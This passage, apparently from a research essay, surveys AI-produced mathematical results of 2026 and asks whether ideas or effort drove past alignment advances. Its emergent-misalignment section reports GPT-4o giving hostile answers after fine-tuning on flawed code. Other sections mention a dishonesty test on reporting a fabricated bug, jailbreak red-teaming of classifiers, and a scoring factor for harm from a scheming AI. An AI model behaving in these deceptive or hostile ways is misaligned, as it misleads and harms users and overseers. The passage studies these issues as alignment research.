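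Suppose each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit neighbors per point by 1.1. Then a set of n points built this way has about n^1.014 unit pairs, however large n gets. Even a tiny steady gain of this kind refutes the conjecture. The version by Alon and colleagues gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Sawin (2026) raised it to 1.014 in the same month in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*.

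Larger number systems can also make the lattice too sparse and many of the choices unusable, which could have cancelled the gain. The model avoided this by using towers of number systems in which both problems stay limited. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such towers.

### What the experts considered new

Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of number theorists. Researchers in coding theory and sphere packing had used similar towers, and others had counted numbers of size one within a fixed system. One new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

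Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had missed it because replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed system gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

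The nine differ on how much insight the result required. Arul Shankar thinks the result shows that AI can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. Thomas Bloom was impressed, but a proof of the conjecture would have impressed him far more. He says a human discoverer would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. He also expects some geometers to be disappointed, because the argument introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

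Timothy Gowers first misheard the news as a proof and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until it got lucky. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. In a rough version, the difficulty is 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time needed to finish the proof with them. An expert without a ten-bit hint can try all 1,024 possibilities, but a 40-bit hint has about a trillion. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random attempt contains the idea.

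The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. That hint carries only one bit of information, but it is surprising because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that the full list of hints is fairly short and that Guth and Katz's proof about a related distance problem would have needed a longer one. He doesn't expect the limit to last, and he bets that AI will soon solve many problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

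Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had met a month earlier and spent as long looking for a counterexample as they later spent studying the AI's, they would have found one, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, a problem that seemed to need a major new idea actually needed more hours from the right experts. Her claim is hard to test now that everyone knows the answer, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

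A second AI system's result offers some support for her view. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, they produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The developers knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem, and they reported the result themselves. Still, if two different models reached the same structure, the idea was probably not a one-in-a-billion accident.

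### Other problems that fell to the same technique

A method is worth more than the answer to one problem if people can use it elsewhere, and people found another use for this one in about a week. The sum-product conjecture concerns how many different numbers result from adding, or from multiplying, pairs of numbers from a set. The numbers 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have 55 sums but only 19 products. The conjecture is that for large sets of size n, at least one of the two counts must be close to n².

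Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets whose numbers of distinct sums and distinct products are both smaller than the conjectured bound by a fixed power of n. The unit distance result had inspired them to try number systems of large degree. They combined a box of numbers that behaves well under addition with one that does so under multiplication. A similar construction already existed in one dimension, but it reduced the counts too little. In many dimensions, the reduction grows fast enough to refute the conjecture.

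Bloom and colleagues say the main ideas were almost entirely human, the reverse of the division of labor in the unit distance result. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated published result. People recognized where else the technique might work after an AI had found its first striking use.

By July, others had extended it. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) grew out of a manuscript in which one author used ChatGPT to find a point set where even fairly small subsets contain the same distance twice. The manuscript's argument combined the new towers with a separate method from combinatorics. Another author had already used the towers against a different conjecture.

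The technique has limits too. The sum-product conjecture remains open for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proves that constructions of this type can't refute it within any fixed number system. Sawin also tried to adapt the unit distance argument to two related problems and found serious obstacles in both.

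### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The pace increased after the summer. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. The average from 2015 to 2025 was about three, none with AI. By the end of November 2026, that year's count was 13, all with AI, although three of those were claims that Wikipedia had not yet listed.

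The main results differ a good deal in how far anyone has confirmed them:

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses | July, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Pagel reports it as a disproof, not just a claim |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids under an outside force | September, by OpenAI | Has a computer-checked proof; mathematicians are still working to understand it |
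| 722 manuscripts on many problems | October, by OpenAI | Just under half of OpenAI's results have computer-checkable proofs |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force | November, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Claimed |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, by Alpöge with Claude | Several independent computer checks passed; no person fully understands the proof |

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite values. OpenAI credited its result to AI agents, but people were also close to it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted related papers on the same day, and that a dispute over credit followed. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*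 (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled. The institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including this one and the Riemann hypothesis.

The results OpenAI released in October came from the same unreleased model as its Navier–Stokes result. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they included claimed proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved the standard three-dimensional version. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

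The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the intended statement and that several independently written checkers accepted it. They also relied on experts' earlier vetting of the statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

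Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found no errors. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the earlier one, and it passed too. Human understanding of the proof is much further behind. The second version of Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, was a 265-page draft. It reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

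Alpöge says he and Claude both made important contributions. He chose the approach, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge also credits Claude with the crucial later steps and says it "far outpaced" him near the end. He says in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense."

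His note, the main evidence on who contributed what, suggests that a person supplied the analogy and the direction, while the AI did mathematics that the person could not have done alone. The proof may well contain important new methods, but nobody can yet say what they are. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes James Maynard, a leading number theorist, who was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

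### How often the attempts succeed

We can learn little about AI's failures from a list of its famous successes. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce what worked and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the human help. Wood also notes that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

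Fixed sets of problems give a better idea of how often AI succeeds. On Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) within a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. If that cost covers all the attempts, the solutions cost an average of at least $44,000 each, which would buy about seven weeks of full-time work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. This is cheap for a problem that specialists have failed to solve. But nobody could have predicted which five would be solved, so a group that cares about one particular problem can't count on getting a solution for $44,000.

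AI succeeds far more often on problems that somebody has already solved. Tao describes the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems whose contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online. Four AI systems tried ten such problems, and experts graded the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The contributors had chosen problems they knew could be solved, which may explain much of the difference. Nobody knows that about an open problem, or about most questions in alignment theory.

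### Proof abundance

The results above come from unusually favorable conditions, because mathematics suits AI better than almost any other research. The work consists of text and symbols, so an agent never has to wait for a laboratory or a volunteer. Tao adds that mathematicians made their foundations explicit in the early twentieth century, so a computer can now check a proof and readers don't have to trust its author. He also notes that mathematicians have spent centuries reworking their theories into textbooks and reference works, which AI systems have learned from.

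Tao is more concerned with how valuable the successes are. Solving problems has long been a good proxy for the other things mathematicians want, because the effort tended to produce new techniques, trained students and better theories. Tao expects AI to weaken that link, because companies that optimize for solved problems may get solutions without those other benefits.

Tao shows this by trying to write down the goal of problem solving. If the goal is only to solve as many problems as possible, people get many wrong proofs. If it is to solve and verify them, they may get correct proofs that nobody understands. So the results must also be well explained, then accepted and used by other mathematicians, and finally absorbed into the field's standard theory. Of these five stages, AI has sped up solving and verifying the most. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest, the most valuable and the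 hardest to speed up with AI.

Mathematics would then go from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, with proofs accumulating faster than people could check, explain or referee them, or fit them into a theory. This has already begun on a website that collects Erdős's problems. The site has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them, no expert has offered to verify the proof. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in software.

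In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and deny that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which people can follow and build on. No human could write an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping the main ideas, so the two kinds of proof used to come together. AI can produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they call that an answer rather than a solution.

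Their standard seems too strict for some purposes. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only what Alpöge proved now hold whether or not anyone understands his proof. The much shorter Lean proof suggests that AI labor can also help with the later stages. Students at Caltech had planned an event where teams would use AI to solve open problems, but after mathematicians protested, they refocused it on finding new proofs of old results. The event now uses AI for the stages that Tao expects to become overloaded.

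### Conjectures, methods and questions

Tao's five stages start from a problem that somebody has already posed. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) criticizes him for this, since the stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics once it exists as a claim. They don't explain where problems and concepts come from, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of contribution.

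Work in mathematics can prove or refute a stated conjecture, invent a method that also works on other problems, or introduce a definition or question that changes what people study. A single piece of work can do all three, but often does only one or two. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois looked for the structure that determines which equations have such a formula. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Abel's original proof is essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

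| Contribution | Evidence from AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Settling a stated conjecture | Strong: several famous problems, some with proofs that independent programs have checked |
| Inventing a reusable method | Moderate: people quickly reused the unit distance technique, though it combined known tools; the Riemann proof may contain more |
| Choosing definitions and questions | Very little: people had posed every one of the famous problems |

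The boundaries are somewhat blurred. An AI that writes a proof of many thousands of lines has to define intermediate objects, and some of those Claude defined may turn out to be important concepts. But a definition inside a proof can be clearly tested by whether it helps to reach the final statement, whereas Galois had no such statement to aim at.

Deciding which direction to search also takes judgment. Shankar noticed that the OpenAI model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample to the common belief. One success isn't enough to tell whether this shows research taste or, as Shankar also suggests, just an inclination to try constructions.

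Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. Little evidence from 2026 contradicts this guess, because hardly anyone has tested it. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous results came from running AI through lists of existing problems, which can't show whether AI can come up with good problems itself. A convincing example would be a definition that an AI proposed and mathematicians then adopted for their own problems.

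### What carries over to alignment theory

Alignment theory already has some precise conjectures, such as ARC's matching sampling principle, and AI results in mathematics are encouraging for work on these. Even if agents settled only one in twenty, that could be a large share of a year's progress for an agenda as small as ARC's.

Refutations might be especially useful. Bloom thinks most of the human effort on the unit distance problem went into trying to prove something false. Theorists who have built a research plan on a conjecture have even more reason to hope it is true. AI agents could spend months trying to refute it at little cost. If they could refute a precise version of the assumption in ARC's plan that Christiano doubts, ARC's researchers could move on to something else.

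The unit distance result should also make people less confident when they call a problem insight-limited. Gowers had thought the conjecture needed another major idea. If Wood is right, it needed people with an unusual mix of knowledge to pursue an unpopular approach. Some alignment problems may be similar. But the OpenAI model could use tools from number theory only because Erdős had stated his question in ordinary mathematical terms. This supports UK AISI's policy of restating alignment problems in the language of established fields, where AI systems already know thousands of techniques.

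The usefulness of an unreadable proof would depend on what it proves. Suppose agents prove that, under stated conditions, an oversight method catches every lie of a certain kind. A developer could rely on the theorem without following the proof, as long as somebody confirmed that the real system met the conditions. A theorist who wanted to learn why the method works in order to design a better one would gain much less.

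The hardest step to carry over to alignment is checking that the theorem states what people mean. This took almost no time for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement for generations and experts had already written it in Lean. No such statement exists where formalization is itself the obstacle, as it is for much of alignment theory. An agent might define deception as asserting something the model represents as false, then prove that a certain training method never produces it. A model that misled people only by leaving things out would satisfy the theorem. Lean would accept the proof, as would the perfect checker in the earlier filtering example if it tested only the logic, so someone would have to notice the missing case to catch the problem.

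## Did new ideas or more effort drive past progress in alignment?

Alignment researchers often have to find the question as well as the answer, unlike the AI systems that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026. The history of alignment may therefore be a better guide than those results to what an alignment agenda needs. For each of six well-known advances, the useful facts are when somebody had the main idea, when it produced results and which input changed in between. If an idea produced results only years later, once the data or processors were available, the field was not short of ideas. If everything else was ready and results followed as soon as somebody had the idea, the field probably was short of ideas.

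### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Nobody can easily write a reward formula for a task like scrambling an egg, and rating everything the system does would take people far too long. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer:

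P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to clips 1 and 2. If r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. The system then learned from the predicted rewards. People typically spent three to five seconds on a comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. They judged less than 1% of what the system did.

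The basic idea was older. The formula dates from 1952, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues say they followed the same approach as work from 2012 and 2014, which handled only small problems. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which had recently begun to succeed on large problems.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the model's story continuations to the original model's 86–88% of the time, depending on the style. They preferred a model trained on 20,000 comparisons to the first only 52–53% of the time, so human data did not limit this task. For summaries, how researchers collected the data mattered more. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, raters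 preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then used a large, high-quality set of comparisons to produce summaries that people preferred to human-written ones.

By 2022, the procedure needed few changes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to follow a broad range of written instructions. They hired 40 contractors and collected about 13,000 training prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 at 175 billion.

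That comparison makes it hard to attribute the five-year wait to model size alone. The largest GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, although it was trained on much less text than GPT-3. OpenAI also lacked suitable prompts at first, because few customers sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write some. The main idea stayed the same from 2017 to 2022, while the models, the human data and the engineering all improved.

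A new idea then made the method simpler. Ziegler and colleagues had added a penalty to keep the trained model π close to the original model ρ. With that penalty, the best possible π satisfies

r = β × log(π/ρ) + c

where β is the strength of the penalty and c depends only on the prompt. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, c cancels out, so developers can train π directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this in 2023 as direct preference optimization, one of several such methods that *InstructionCP* (2024) lists. The penalty and the comparison formula were both in the 2019 paper, so deriving the shortcut took no further data or processors.

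Human feedback also turned out to have a serious weakness. In October 2023, Anthropic reported evidence that it contributes to sycophancy.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in December 2022 to replace human labels for harmfulness with AI ratings based on written principles. A model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI rater then uses the principles to pick the better answer from each of many pairs.

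This works only if the model can act on criticism. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), from eight months earlier, tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence according to written feedback. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was right 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version was right 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest versions were right about 1% of the time. This was only one narrow task, but the results suggest that someone who thought of constitutional AI in 2019 could not have made it work.

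GPT-3 had existed since 2020, though, so a large enough model was probably available for about two years before Anthropic published constitutional AI. Better models made the method possible, but somebody still had to think of it.

Anthropic has continued to build on the idea of training AI systems with written principles. In February 2025, it reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours red teaming a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which block jailbreaks, without finding a universal jailbreak. In 2026, it began teaching models the content of their written principles before the rest of their alignment training.

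### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes each state of a model using only a few features from a long list. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the same principle in 1996 to explain how the brain might represent images. By the end of 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues were testing it on small networks. In October 2023, Anthropic used it to find readable features in a single-layer language model, and said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science.

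At first, results matched that forecast. In May 2024, Anthropic used essentially the same method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. The main change in those seven months was the amount of compute and engineering.

Researchers began to doubt the features when they tried to use them. In Google DeepMind's negative results of March 2025, simpler detectors trained on labeled examples were better than the features at recognizing harmful intent in prompts. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's language model interpretability team, gives one possible reason in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Sparse autoencoders select for sparsity, not importance, so someone still has to separate the useful features from the rest. He considers the autoencoders useful but "somewhat limited and flawed." Engineering solved the problem of scale, but more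 of the same engineering may not make the features more useful.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They had been studying whether models can describe behavior they pick up in training. In early 2025, they reported that after they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, it gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

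In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a security class. The broad misbehavior disappeared, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

OpenAI began letting customers retrain GPT-4o only in August 2024, so better access to models may have helped. More work of almost any kind with retrained models would also have made such an accidental discovery more likely. But somebody had to ask the model about subjects other than code and take the strange answers seriously. An agent that scored the model only on its code would have missed the effect.

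Other researchers soon reproduced it in much smaller open models. In June 2025, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly influenced the behavior, which is some evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful despite the earlier doubts. OpenAI also reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the behavior.

### Logical induction

In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it doesn't allow the sensible estimate that an uncomputed digit of π has a 10% chance of being 7.

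Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. They required that no trader using an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that its prices will reflect many patterns in mathematics before anyone has proved the statements involved.

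The advance needed theorists' time and a new way to state the problem, but no human data, experiments or frontier model. The algorithm is far too slow to run on realistic problems, and ten years later it has had little use in practice. ARC's work on neural networks also involves reasoning without complete proofs, but ARC wants estimates that are practical to compute for a real network.

### The J-space

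In July 2026, Anthropic researchers found a way to read some of what a language model is working on before it writes anything. At each layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in h would affect the final layer at the current word and all later words. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

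J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They multiplied a state by J, then applied the model's usual step for turning its final state into words. This produces a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the part of the model's activity it captures the J-space. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven."

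To check whether the model used this information, Gurnee and colleagues split its representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the much larger part outside the J-space had the same effect 5% of the time.

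Most of the ingredients already existed. The logit lens, from 2020, is the same calculation without J, and the tuned lens, from 2023, has a separate correction for each layer. Other researchers had averaged Jacobians (tables of derivatives like those in J) to study how models connect facts. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) had calculated Jacobians for open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The analogy that guided many of the experiments came from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once.

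Compute was not the obstacle. Nanda reports that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which applied the lens to a model that also handles images, found the broad difference between early and late layers with a single prompt. Nanda's team gave the paper to a coding agent, which reproduced the method "pretty well" on an open model, though he recommends checking such work. Several results held up on that model, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. By July 10, Lin and Chanin had made the lens available for 12 models (*Welcome to the J-Space*, 2026).

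The main missing input was a decision about what to measure. The tuned lens was trained to match the model's final prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it therefore skipped ahead to the answer. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", it showed "red" from just over a third of the way through the model, while the J-lens showed "Mars" first. More work on the tuned lens's objective might have made it even better at predicting the answer without helping it find the steps.

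Stronger models may have helped too, but the evidence is weak. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in one small model and at 22 of 23 in another. The test measured how well each tool predicted the words the model was about to produce, not whether it found unspoken steps.

It is also unclear how much the neuroscience contributed. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues recount in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the researchers looked for representations the model could report and found that the model also used them for flexible reasoning. But Nanda had already suspected, without the brain analogy, that models need a working memory for intermediate results. A mathematical explanation came only in October, when Ostrow, Qian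 and colleagues worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) which features the lens tends to find. They take no position on whether those features form a global workspace.

The result has already led to a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on principles from Anthropic's constitution when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it. In a test where it had to report on work containing a fabricated software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they removed the related concepts from the J-space. They don't claim that watching the J-space would catch every dangerous plan, and it is too early to know whether the lens will disappoint in practice as sparse autoencoders did.

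### What changed before each advance

| Advance | Main idea | Results | What changed in between | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | By 2012 | 2017 in games and simulated robots; 2022 in following instructions | Deep learning, language models, human data | Inputs other than ideas |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 2022 | Models became able to act on written criticism | Capable models, then a fairly simple idea |
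| Sparse autoencoders | 1996 in neuroscience; 2022 for language models | 2023 in small models; 2024 in production models | Compute and engineering | Compute and hours; perhaps an idea for making the features useful |
| Emergent misalignment | None beforehand | 2025 | Outsiders could retrain stronger models | Someone to run the experiment and notice the effect |
| Logical induction | 2016 | A theorem in 2016; little practical use | Nothing that made it practical | New ideas |
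| J-space | Ingredients from 1988 to 2025 | 2026 | Researchers combined the ingredients to look for unspoken concepts | New ideas |

The table doesn't clearly support either answer, and its dates depend on which work counts as the original idea. Learning from preferences took 70 years to reach InstructGPT if the idea was the 1952 formula, but only five if it was the 2017 method. A determined search can find a predecessor for almost any success, which makes the insight behind it seem smaller than it was.

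### Why the record is hard to read

The number of successes people remember from each kind of research depends on how many projects of that kind the field attempted. If a field runs 90 projects that extend known methods and ten that look for new concepts, and one in ten of each succeeds, its history will contain nine successes from effort and one from new ideas, even though an extra project of either kind would have the same chance of success. Applied alignment research has had far more people than conceptual research for years, so a long list of applied successes would not show that applied work made better use of researchers' time.

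The table also omits failures. It has no row for eliciting latent knowledge, because nobody has solved it, or for the many variations on known methods that researchers tried and abandoned. A list of advances that changed practice would also leave out logical induction, which is evidence that a good idea can go ten years without much use.

Ideas and effort also grew together. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI gained larger models, more human data and better techniques, so dates alone can't show which mattered most. Experiments within a single study are better evidence because researchers changed one input and kept most of the others the same. Four times as many human preference comparisons hardly improved GPT-2's style, and 100 times as many prompts hardly improved the J-lens. A larger model was much better at using written feedback. These results come close to the ten-percent test, but each applies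 to one experiment rather than a whole agenda.

Ideas borrowed from other fields are even harder to classify as new ideas or effort. An agent that reads widely and tries thousands of combinations might connect a theory of vision with language models, in which case the borrowing would count as effort. It would help to know whether anyone could have scored the attempts beforehand. Agents could have tested many versions of sparse autoencoders, because researchers can easily measure how sparse and accurate a description is. They could also have tested many lenses on Gurnee and colleagues' benchmark of hidden intermediate steps, but only after someone had decided that those steps were worth finding.

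### The case for effort and the case for ideas

People who think effort matters most can cite the years of work behind InstructGPT, as well as the J-lens and direct preference optimization. The last two took few resources to test, and most of their ingredients had been public for three or four years. A field with thousands of tireless agents might have tried such combinations much sooner. On this view, some apparent shortages of insight arose because too few people were trying things.

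The opposing argument is that the field already had hundreds of researchers during those years, and they mostly worked on other things. Interpretability teams put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, using measures that turned out to predict usefulness poorly. Doubling the number of researchers might just have produced more of the same work. The 2017 method also shows how much labor an idea can save. It needed only a few hours of human comparisons, while rating everything a system did would have taken people hundreds or thousands of hours.

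The argument for effort is more convincing if the extra agents try different things. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study, the agents did so only when people gave each one its own direction. Just adding agents in 2023 therefore probably would not have produced the J-lens, though agents told to explore unusual ways of reading a model's layers might have found it.

### What the record can predict

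The history suggests that once a method works on a small scale and researchers can measure whether it still works on a larger one, more compute and skilled hours can often extend it. That took about seven months for sparse autoencoders and five years for learning from preferences. The extended method may still be less useful than people hoped.

The record is almost no help in predicting when someone will find a missing idea. Three of the six advances were held up mainly by something other than the lack of an idea, if constitutional AI is counted as one of the three. The six are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 12% to 88%.

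Researchers could learn more by taking a model whose training data ended before July 2026, giving its agents only the earlier literature and a fixed budget, and counting how often they invent something as good as the J-lens. Nanda's coding agent had the finished paper, so its success shows only that the method was easy to implement. The hard part would be writing the instructions. Asking for a better way to find a model's unspoken intermediate steps would give away much of the idea, while asking for progress in interpretability might lead the agents to return to sparse autoencoders.

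## Which agendas would speed up most if skilled AI labor were cheap?

Since history can't predict when a missing idea will arrive, a forecast has to start from the kind of work that each agenda involves. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, from January 2026, does this with a scoring model. Its author asked in what order ten areas of AI research would become ten times faster than today with AI's help. Five areas concern safety and the other five make AI more capable. Each has a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI could speed the area up more easily. These are the scores for the safety areas:

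| Factor | Weight | Evaluations | Control | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Work is routine, not creative | 1.5 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| AI has papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Success is easy to verify | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Labor, not compute, is scarce | 2.5 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
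| A scheming AI could do little harm | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| **Weighted average** | | 5.93 | 5.78 | 5.53 | 4.76 | 4.04 |

"Evaluations" here means only tests for dangerous capabilities. The areas that make AI more capable average 6.45, compared with 5.21 for safety areas, so the author expects most capability areas to speed up first.

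The scores are informed guesses. The author skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for creativity. The author, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then each scored every factor. The final figures weight the author's score and the models' average five to three, so a 4 from the author and an 8 from the models would give 5.5. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly.

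### How theory can score 10 and come last

Alignment theory ranks last, even though it has the maximum score for being short of labor rather than compute. That factor accounts for 72% of theory's points. Without it, theory's average would fall from 4.04 to 1.60, while scalable oversight, the next lowest, would still average 3.94.

The 10 means only that theorists wouldn't have to wait for processors. It doesn't mean that AI could do their work, or that more hours of that work would help. An agenda with plenty of compute may still lack ideas or labor, and this factor doesn't show which.

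A weighted average makes the problem worse because it lets one strength offset a fatal weakness. If agents can't tell a good definition of deception from a bad one, it is little consolation that they can write definitions without a processor queue. A weighted geometric mean is stricter, because it multiplies the scores:

G = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₇^w₇)^(1/8.6)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and 8.6 is the sum of the weights. For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues used an unweighted version of this formula to combine their benchmark scores.

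| Agenda | Weighted average in the forecast | Weighted geometric mean (recalculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 5.93 | 5.39 |
| Control | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 5.17 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 4.44 |
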